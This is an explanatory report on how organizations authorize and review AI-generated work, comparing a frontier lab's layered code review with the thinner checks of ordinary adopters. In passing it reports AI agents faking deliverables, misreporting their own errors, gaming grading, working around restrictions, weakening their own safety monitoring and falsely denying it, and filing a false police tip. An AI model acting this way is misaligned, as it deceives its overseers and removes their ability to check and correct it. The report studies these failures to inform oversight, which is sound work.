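# Authorizing AI-generated work in organizations that lack a frontier lab's means of checking it

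## What does it mean to authorize AI-generated work, and why does it still need checking?

Organizations of every size now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write text, sort requests, recommend choices and operate other software. Most of this work comes from large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and images to respond to what a user types or uploads. Authorization is the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that a piece of this work may take effect, for example that a letter may be sent, a payment made or a job applicant rejected.

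Organizations used signatures, spending limits and managers' approvals to authorize work long before AI. People who relied on these controls assumed that work took longer to produce than to review, which is often no longer true with AI. An authorization can cover one output or a whole class of them. A manager who approves a refund authorizes one payment, while a manager who sets software to pay every refund under $50 may authorize thousands, most of which nobody will ever look at.

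### Draft, recommendation, decision, action

A hypothetical retailer with 40 employees sells household goods online. A customer writes that a $180 lamp arrived broken, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. AI output can serve as a draft, a recommendation, a decision or an action in handling that request.

When an employee has already decided to pay a customer, she needs the AI only to draft the reply. Before sending it, she has to check the wording for mistakes, such as a promise the shop cannot keep or another customer's name. A mistake she catches takes her a minute to fix.

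When the AI makes a recommendation, it reads the order record, the photograph and the returns policy and proposes a full refund, and the employee decides whether to approve it. She now needs to check both the facts and the reasoning. To do that properly, she has to open the same record and look at the same photograph, which is most of the work the AI should have saved her. The temptation to skip this check is called automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when their own judgment or other evidence should have stopped them.

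When the AI makes the decision, a clerk or a payment queue carries it out without anyone having to agree. The head of customer service authorized the decision earlier, by allowing the system to settle refunds of this kind. Someone therefore has to check the rules beforehand, the queue before payments run, or a sample of closed cases. Refusals need as much attention as approvals, because a customer who was wrongly refused may simply leave, and the accounts won't show it.

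When the AI takes the action itself, there is no queue either. The AI is then an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools or change things in other systems. It pays the $180, emails the customer and adjusts the stock count. The shop can limit in advance what the agent may do, and it can attempt a rollback, which returns a system or decision to its earlier state after an error is found. Even here, rollback only partly works. The shop can correct the stock count in seconds, but the money is awkward to recover and the email can't be unsent.

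These roles depend on how the organization uses the output, whatever the vendor calls the product. An employee who sends forty drafts without reading them is using a drafting tool as an agent. The role alone also doesn't determine how dangerous a use is. An agent that refunds $9 mugs can do less harm than a draft contract that nobody reads closely. That is a reason to compare the expected loss (the chance of an error times its cost) with the cost of checking. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about outside assessment. One model may both screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening warrants outside assessment.

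### Testing the model and checking the work

Checking AI can mean either model evaluation or output review. Model evaluation tests what a model can do and tends to do, before or apart from any particular piece of work. Output review checks a particular piece of work before or after it takes effect. The retailer could evaluate a model by running 1,000 old refund requests through it and counting the mistakes. It would review an output by checking whether this customer should get $180 for this lamp.

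Suppose the model gets 980 of the 1,000 right. Its error rate, the share of outputs that a competent reviewer would reject under a stated definition of error, is 2%. The shop can expect about one bad refund in fifty, but it doesn't know which one, and the bad one will probably look much like the other forty-nine.

Even the 2% figure holds only while conditions stay the same. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should cover only the version, purpose, users, data and connected tools that the evaluators examined, and that a new version of the model calls for a new assessment. If the retailer rewrites its returns policy in January, or its software vendor switches models, the 2% no longer applies. A good model can also reach a wrong answer by reasoning correctly from an incorrect order record.

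Many organizations will run no tests of their own and will rely on published benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a formal argument for treating these scores with caution. It expresses a model's score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from test questions that leaked into the training data, for instance), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. As models outgrow the questions, B falls and the noise grows, so that halving B quadruples the variance that noise adds to the score. Even a perfect benchmark would measure only q, a property of the model, and the work itself would remain unchecked.

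Output review cannot replace model evaluation. A shop that has reviewed how its agent handled 200 honest refund requests has learned little about how the agent would treat a customer who hides instructions to it in a message.

### What software can check

Some output review needs no human judgment. A mechanical check is a test that software can run with a definite result, such as whether a sum balances, whether a cited source exists or whether a piece of code gives the right answer for a known input (a unit test). Programming and bookkeeping have many of these checks because people built them to catch one another's mistakes. Double-entry accounts record every transaction twice, so an error in only one of the entries makes the two totals differ. For the lamp, software can confirm that the order exists, that the customer paid $180, that the return period is still open and that nobody has already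 refunded the order. Such checks cost almost nothing to run and can be applied to every case.

A mechanical check can't determine whether a lamp broke in the courier's van or on the customer's kitchen floor. It needs a condition that someone can state in advance and that software can test using data it holds. Advice seldom offers one, because whether it was right to drop a supplier depends on what would have happened otherwise. A strategy may take years to show results, and by then other causes have affected them too. Judgments about people often lack even an agreed standard, since interviewers disagree about what makes a good manager, and the company never sees how the applicant it rejected would have done.

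AI-generated work can also pass a mechanical check and still be bad. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety on how AI agents perform at freelance work, describes a client's brief for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was untextured and malformed. The picture would have passed a test that the image file existed and opened. To find the fake, a reviewer had to open the 3D project and look at the geometry.

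### How often current models get real work right

The bathroom project comes from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether AI agents can do paid freelance work from start to finish. It contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and a human professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, at a median cost of $200; the means were 28.9 hours and about $633.

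An agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The researchers had first tried detailed scoring rubrics but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards.

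In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had reached 15.8%. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months, so the 2025 figure is no longer a good reason to dismiss AI agents.

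That score also means an error rate of 58.7%, if an error is any work that falls short of the professional's. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5, the model that Anthropic recommends for most everyday coding and knowledge work, meets the professional's standard on 21.3% of projects, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does so on 20.8%. An organization that follows Anthropic's recommendation therefore gets a model that falls short on nearly four projects in five. The testing conditions were generous. For the July scores, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize its drafts, with a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5.

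In the 2025 tests, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. Software can catch a corrupted file, or a video that runs 8 seconds where the client asked for 8 minutes, but recognizing poor quality takes someone who knows what good work looks like. Evaluators took only 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, but they could compare each deliverable with a professional's finished version, which an organization won't have if it gives the job to AI from the start.

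None of these figures applies directly to the lamp. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists customer service among the kinds of work the benchmark excludes. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the benchmark's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

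An organization can better judge how well models would do its work by testing them on its own tasks, as the research group Epoch AI did. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of the runs unable to return an answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models being tested. Yet Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

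### Right once and right every time

If an organization's cases are easy, the main question is whether a model handles them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), measured consistency in 18 models. The team wrote 544 questions that most people can solve, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times.

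Single-try accuracy is the share of correct answers. The team's stricter measure is the chance that all sixteen answers are correct when a model tries each of a family's four questions four times. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The family's score is the product of these chances over its four questions. A single wrong answer can lower this score sharply. A model that answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 95.8% on the family and a strict score of 33.3%.

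| Model | Single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong on only some tries. Asking again would expose only the errors that vary between tries.

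The rates do not apply to everyday requests, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly while the team was writing them. Human reviewers are not fully reliable either. People working alone, without a calculator or a search engine, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models achieved.

The retailer can learn more from the kinds of mistakes than from their number. Errors in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers, and a refund claim often rests on a photograph or a scanned receipt. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues classified, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, the sort of error a quick look misses. The models usually gave no warning. OpenAI's hedged in 7% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. The risk of error also grows when an agent carries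 out several steps in a row. If it reads the message, finds the order, judges the photograph, applies the policy, pays and replies, and each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, all six succeed about 89% of the time.

### Frontier labs and adopters

A frontier lab is a company that builds and trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An adopter is an organization of any size or sector that uses AI built by others in its own work. Kalkar and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, and observe that adopters need to test AI in their own setting but rarely have the information they need from developers to do so.

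The models are easy to get. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to individuals, small teams and large enterprises, at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. It tests the model before release and monitors its use for safety, but neither step establishes whether a particular customer's lamp arrived broken. The labs have surrounded their models with tests, reviewers, monitoring and rollback systems for their own AI-generated work. The retailer can buy the same model, but it has to find its own way of telling a wrong refund from a right one, with whatever time its customer service staff can spare.

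## How do frontier labs check the work their own AI does?

Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes in detail how one of the company's teams checks code written by Claude. The team builds Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, and Wang reports that Claude now writes about 90% of the agent's code. Other teams at the company also have much more code to check, as Anthropic's main shared codebase went from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September.

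Nobody can read that much code line by line. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace without anyone planning it, because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it.

The Claude Code team therefore set a target for people's time. Most changes should go in with at most one person involved, without an increase in incidents or reverts (changes that are rolled back). The team counts human approvals and comments on each change and measures how long the change waits for a person. It tracks reverts and incidents because reading less saves no time if people later spend just as long on repairs. The one person involved may be the change's author, so the team can meet the target without another person reading the change.

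### One change, from request to release

Suppose users complain that Claude Code freezes when they paste in a very long text, and an engineer asks Claude to fix it. After writing the fix, Claude has to check it before anyone else looks, so it runs the team's tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code. The team asks Claude to show the output of these checks, so the engineer gets a test result or a screenshot along with Claude's assurance that the fix works. A good test would freeze on the old code and pass on the new.

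A second agent then reads the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it, so it has to judge the code without knowing why the first agent thought it was correct.

The change now becomes a pull request, a formal proposal to add it to the shared code. Automated tests run on every pull request to check the code on several platforms and confirm that the program still builds and packages properly, and any failure blocks the change.

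Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each suspected bug. The engineer sees only the findings that pass the vote, ranked by severity. The vote is there to filter out false alarms, because engineers soon stop reading a reviewer that raises many of them. A separate security review looks for weaknesses an attacker could use. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.

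*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), citing Anthropic's post, reports that the agents writing and reviewing one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions that the team also had a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change.

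Next, a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, determines whether the change requires approval from no one, one person or two. When it requires no approval, the team has in effect authorized that class of changes in advance, much as the retailer's manager did with refunds under $50. If the classifier labels a dangerous change as harmless, it may go unread.

According to paddo, changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier's result, and an agent's approval never counts as a substitute. These parts include billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that configure the automated tests. A broken updater could keep a repair from reaching users, and an agent that could freely edit the test configuration could switch off the tests meant to catch its mistakes. Anthropic's tools for customers have a similar safeguard. *A practical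 guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that the command that submits a change and looks after it will not commit edits to files that set rules for Claude, so the developer has to commit those by hand.

Once approved, the paste fix joins a merge queue. The automated checks run again on the latest version of the shared code with the fix applied, because changes that work separately can fail when combined.

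Anthropic's employees get the new version first. The change is behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. It then goes to users who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable one. The change's author and the engineer on call watch for problems. If the fix garbles pasted Japanese, they can turn off the flag, revert the change or add a correction.

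A simple change can go through this whole process in a day. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that began when Anthropic's documentation misled a customer into thinking that a certain key would give access to some usage data. A product manager asked a Claude agent whether anyone was already fixing the error, and the agent wrote the correction. Claude's review found no reason to block it, a person responsible for documentation signed off, an approval agent passed it, and the correction went in that evening.

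### More changes, a smaller share reverted

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

The total number of reverts may still have risen. If the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, it would have reverted 50. If it had merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it would have reverted 60. Each change would have become safer, but the people who deal with broken ones would have had 20% more to do. (These rates are invented. A fall of 40% could equally be from 0.5% to 0.3%.)

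Anthropic is also reporting on its own process, and it sells the main parts of that process. It had no control group, such as a similar team that kept the old process over the same months, so other causes could explain some of the fall. The models writing the code may have improved. Agents may also have made it worthwhile to submit many small changes, which rarely need reverting. And unless the team counted reverts within a fixed period after each merge, the September changes had less time to be reverted before the post appeared on October 15.

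Counting reverts also leaves out faults that nobody noticed and faults that the team corrected with a later change instead of undoing the original. The totals don't separate the effect of Claude's review from that of the tests, the flags or the human approvals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) calls Claude's review one layer of a broader process. A customer who buys only that layer has no reason to expect a 40% fall.

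The share of changes that were reverted fell while the team doubled its output and moved most of its reading to machines. This makes it less plausible that such a shift leads to a surge of broken changes. The result is useful evidence for organizations with similar layers of checks, but much weaker evidence for others.

### What Code Review finds and what it costs

Anthropic sells the bug-hunting layer as Code Review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a preview of the product in March 2026, when the company was already using it on nearly all its own code changes. The share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before Code Review to 54% with it.

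Code Review found issues more often in larger changes. It found them in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Small changes can still be dangerous. One engineer made a one-line change to a live service, the sort of edit that usually gets a quick approval, and Code Review flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step that confirms who a user is. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it on their own.

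Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes bad findings that engineers ignored without marking. It also excludes bugs that Code Review missed, which matter most to an organization deciding whether to skip human review. The rise from 16% to 54% doesn't measure missed bugs either, because it counts comments, and a comment may not be about a real bug.

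According to paddo, the Claude Code team looks for what its reviewer misses by turning every past incident into a test. It keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the change raises the reviewer's score. A new customer has no such collection of incidents, or at least none that software can run.

In March, a review cost $15 to $25 on average and took about 20 minutes. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's manual, gave the same price range in August. By the general release on October 15, most reviews took 6 to 10 minutes, according to 林's Chinese-language news report, *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍* (2026).

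For a team that makes 100 changes a month, the bill depends mostly on how often reviews run. According to the manual, a team can review each change once, review it again after every push (each time the developer uploads a revised version), or start reviews by hand.

| When reviews run | Reviews a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, on the 20 riskiest changes | 20 | $300–500 |
| Once on every change | 100 | $1,500–2,500 |
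| After every push, at four pushes a change | 400 | $6,000–10,000 |

Reviewing every change once costs between $18,000 and $30,000 a year. If a developer costs $75 an hour, each review costs as much as 12 to 20 minutes of the developer's time, which is cheap for a careful look at 1,000 lines but expensive for checking a corrected typo.

Dealing with the findings also takes time. If 54 of the 100 changes draw comments and each set takes 15 minutes, the team spends another 13.5 hours a month. Agents can do some of that work, but someone still has to notice when they change code to fix a bug that doesn't exist.

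The manual also describes gaps that a busy team could easily overlook. By default, a finding never blocks a change, however severe. An open finding does block a change on the Claude Code team, but in August a customer who wanted the same rule had to program it. A review that crashes or times out doesn't restart automatically. When a team reaches its monthly spending cap, reviews stop until the next billing period or until an administrator raises the cap. A $1,000 cap covers between 40 and 66 reviews. Later changes go in unreviewed unless somebody sees the notice that Code Review posts and acts on it.

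### What the money doesn't buy

Even a team that pays for every review lacks much of what supports the reviewer at Anthropic, and the largest gap may be the test suite. Claude can check its own work only against tests that already exist or that it writes itself. If a company's online shop has twelve tests, passing all twelve shows very little. By default, Code Review looks for bugs that would break the running program and doesn't report missing tests unless asked.

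The process also needs people who know the system. Anthropic's customer guide *ai in the pr review loop* calls for written project instructions and a rule that a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, approves each change. Under the guide, people are expected to focus on whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. At a 40-person retailer whose website was built by a contractor three years ago, perhaps nobody can answer either question.

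Heavy use of AI review may make such people scarcer. Wang and co-authors write that code review builds a shared understanding of the code as well as finding bugs. Osmani similarly wrote in June that engineers used to learn how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Anthropic can perhaps manage without one because it has its tests and its staff on call, but a small company's only safeguard may be the one developer who understands its payment code.

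Staged release is also hard to buy. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code for their own work, so they run into many of its faults before customers do, but the retailer's staff rarely buy lamps from their own shop. The shop could still show a new checkout page to 5% of visitors first, which costs little if its software allows it. If the page is faulty, turning it off with a feature flag prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done.

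Anthropic now sells more of the process than it did in March, when it said that approving a change was still up to a human. In November it launched Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two beta agents. One works on failed tests and review comments, and the other can approve changes under a policy the customer writes. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* advises customers to start with one repository, where a project's code is stored, and to let the approval agent post verdicts without effect until they match those of the team's reviewers. This is a form of staged permission. Anthropic also warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

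That trial period requires competent reviewers to compare the agent with, and the policy requires someone who knows which changes are dangerous. TELUS, a telecommunications company that Anthropic quotes as a customer, still keeps a person in the loop and uses the agents to direct that person's time to the changes that need it.

### The same model on both sides

Claude writes most of the code in this process and also does the automated reviewing. The developer paddo, who uses many of the same layers of review, objects that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude, so their votes are not independent and they share any blind spot Claude has. In paddo's own logs, models from other companies found a serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed.

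Those numbers are rough, as paddo says. One large change accounted for 12 of the 29, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews. The logs also can't show how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found, so some of the benefit may come simply from reviewing the code twice.

The objection still applies strongly to the parts of the process that rely on a model's opinion, but less to the process as a whole, because tests, flags and people can fail in different ways from Claude. If six layers each caught half of all bugs, and their misses were independent, only about 1.6% of bugs would pass all six. Many more get through when the layers miss the same bugs.

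Mistakes that come from misunderstanding a request are especially likely to get past automated checks. If Claude wrongly decides that the paste fix should cut off long texts, it may write a test that expects this. The test passes, and a second copy of Claude may find the result reasonable. If the classifier sends the change to a person who knows that users paste in whole contracts, that person would see the problem at once.

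### Outside evaluators inside the labs

The labs have also begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

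OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In November, after an assessment that drew on internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. An internal reviewer might have found that harder to say. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check part of the assessment.

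These evaluators examine models and the claims companies make about them. They don't approve the paste fix, let alone anything a customer does with Claude. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) likewise reports on how a model behaves. In tests built to tempt it, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its own grading.

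### When the labs' own checks failed

The labs' 2026 disclosures show that their controls also fail. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

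OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by mid-October, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

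Most of these failures involved agents acting on live systems, so they are weak evidence of how many bugs code review misses. They are more relevant to an organization that plans to let an agent pay refunds or send emails. An agent may do something it was instructed not to do, and its report of what it did can be false. The retailer would do better to withhold a permission in the payment system itself and to check the agent's report against the bank's records.

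Detection can also be slow, even at a company with specialists to do it. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

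## What checks do ordinary organizations have, and how large is the gap?

Most organizations that use AI say a person checks at least some of what it produces. Far fewer have tested the AI on their own cases, agreed on what a proper check involves, or counted the errors that reviewers miss. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys in which managers and staff describe their own organizations. Companies that sell AI products or advice paid for some of these surveys.

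### Small firms rely on someone reading the output

Many firms have no AI-generated work to check yet. Between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). AI use is more common among larger firms, and the bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18% of firms using AI in a business function around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers.

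The best figures on checking in small firms are British. In early 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) paid for a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses with at least five employees. *AI Adoption Research* reports that 84% of the businesses using AI had at least some human input or checking of its output, 67% had a significant amount, and 2% had none.

These answers are reassuring, but they don't show what the checking involved. Significant checking could mean reading an email before sending it or comparing every figure in a report with its source. The interviewers also spoke to whoever oversaw technology at each business, who may not know what colleagues paste into ChatGPT. DSIT acknowledges that the survey can't capture AI use that management doesn't know about.

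Few of these businesses had a procedure for this checking. Most bought ready-made tools. In follow-up interviews, the smallest firms often said they chose AI by trial and error. Someone at a London firm with fewer than ten employees called the process "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" and gave the firm's size as the reason.

For the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), Ipsos questioned 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Among businesses that handle digital data, 51% of those with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 82% of those with 250 or more. Among AI users of all sizes, 17% had no policy on AI. Even among large businesses, only 56% had a formal written policy.

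Only 5% of the AI users had tools that make decisions without human involvement, and the share was 8% among large businesses. Most small firms therefore seem to use AI for drafts and recommendations, as the retailer's employee does when she asks for a reply about the lamp. The 5% figure may be too low, because a business may not count the fraud filter in its payment software as an automated decision. But if it is roughly right, the main check that small firms have is human sign-off, which is a person's approval of an individual output.

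### Software teams review nearly everything but measure little

Software teams are the easiest adopters to compare with a frontier lab because they do the same kind of work as the Claude Code team. LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if readers conclude that their review process is overloaded.

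Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents...*, reports that 82% of respondents said developers still checked all or most of the AI's code by hand before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Answers to another question show that the reading can be shallow. 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

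Reviewers also have more to read. Half the respondents said that each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests since the team adopted AI, and 67% said that pull requests had gotten larger. The biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to 45%, was review capacity, which is how much AI output an organization's competent people and tools can check properly in a given time. The sponsor's interest is a reason for caution about the 45% figure. The admissions about shallow reading are more convincing because respondents had little to gain from making them.

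At 47% of the respondents' organizations, AI agents review their own code. Anthropic does this too, but as one of several layers of checks. Only 14% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organizations had guidelines but applied them inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself. Sixty-eight percent said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed a closer look, whereas the Claude Code team has a classifier to sort them.

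Only 22% of respondents said their organizations tracked escaped defects, the bugs that reach users, and 24% said theirs tracked no review metrics at all. Tracking defects might let a team without standards see its mistakes and adjust. More organizations (30%) tracked how many tokens their AI used, which helps them monitor spending but not code quality.

Nearly three-quarters of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This check can catch false alarms but not bugs the tool misses, because those are never flagged.

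### Tests that passed before the customer complained

In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 readers and panel members, who chose to take part, on whether their organizations would let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes...* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for organizations that deploy autonomous agents. Some 56% already allowed certain changes without human review or were building systems to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. Of these organizations, 32% already allowed such changes for particular low-risk agents or tasks. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

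Companies rarely change policy that much in a month, and different people answered each time. The higher proportion of final purchasing decision-makers in August (53%, up from 44% in July) doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped among them, from 88% to 61%. But about 118 of the 140 respondents worked at organizations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Self-selection adds an error that nobody can calculate. The share was two-thirds in VentureBeat's June survey, as quoted by Machine Learning Times, so it didn't decline steadily across the three surveys. Still, the surveys show that many organizations with agents have given up human sign-off for some changes or plan to.

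Respondents also had reason to doubt their tests. Among those whose organizations test AI before deployment, 61% said that at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or language model feature passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw.

This figure counts companies that had at least one such failure, so it can't be read as an error rate. One failure in 500 releases counts the same as ten in 20, and a company that watches its systems closely will notice failures that another misses. The figure does mean that passing an internal test was often not enough. The retailer could test its agent on 1,000 old refund requests and still be unprepared for December, when customers start asking about gifts that someone else paid for.

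Monitoring live work would catch some of what the tests miss. In VentureBeat's June survey, only about a quarter of organizations ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, and 17% had no dedicated tool for evaluating agents. The survey covered 157 respondents at organizations with at least 100 employees, so it would have excluded the 40-person retailer.

In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to be the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, while 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems and 21% chose automated tests. The difference between human review and monitoring was not statistically significant.

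### Missing context and no scalable way to qualify the work

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) offers an explanation of why organizations struggle to check AI's work. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, of which seven had more than 1,000 employees and three had fewer than 100. Companies in Software Center, a research partnership, paid for part of the study.

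The researchers rated each company by the most advanced AI practice in its normal software development. Seven companies were at Level 1, where employees use AI as an assistant. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle limited tasks such as writing documentation or analyzing faults. One was at Level 3, where agents pass parts of a job to one another under human direction. None had reached the levels at which AI builds or maintains whole software systems. Four of the companies had experimented with more advanced uses but had not made them part of normal work.

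One cause was missing context, which the researchers call "information asymmetry". Companies keep what they know in code, documents, requirements and regulations that different people maintain. An agent may not be able to reach all of this material or use it all at once. It may also handle a company's own programming languages and protocols badly because its training data contained little about them. Confidentiality rules can make this worse by forcing a company to run a smaller, less capable model on its own computers. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers when "the agents do not have all the information".

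Supplying the information takes work as well. One company put its internal documentation into a database that its agents could search, and then had to keep updating the database because the code changed constantly. At the retailer, an employee might have promised the customer a replacement lamp by phone and never written it down. An agent that reads only the order record would approve the refund, and the customer would get both the refund and the lamp.

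The other cause was what the researchers call "qualification absence". Qualifying an output means establishing that it is acceptable for its purpose. Tests and similar tools catch particular faults, but they can't fully establish that a program does what the company meant it to do. People can judge that, but the companies had no automated way to do so for a growing volume of work.

One company that works under safety regulations built a group of agents to assess risks. The agents broke malfunction scenarios into parts, judged how severe each was and produced a table of requirements. The company could not use the agents for safety work, which required documented limits on the tool's behavior, because they could answer the same question differently each time. A regulated company in the study also required two people to review code, which reduces errors but uses up review capacity faster.

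Each cause makes the other harder to fix. A reviewer who doesn't know about the phone call can't tell that the refund is wrong, and an automated test can't catch the error either. But recording the call would not by itself give the shop a way to judge its other refunds.

The study is more useful for explaining the gap than for measuring it. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues relied on what participants told them and recruited through professional networks, which favored people already interested in AI. Most of the companies were large, and a small firm that keeps its orders, messages and policies in one system may be missing less context than a manufacturer with decades of old software. The study's Level 3 company had a single cloud platform and not much old software, but its employees still had to judge whether the output made sense.

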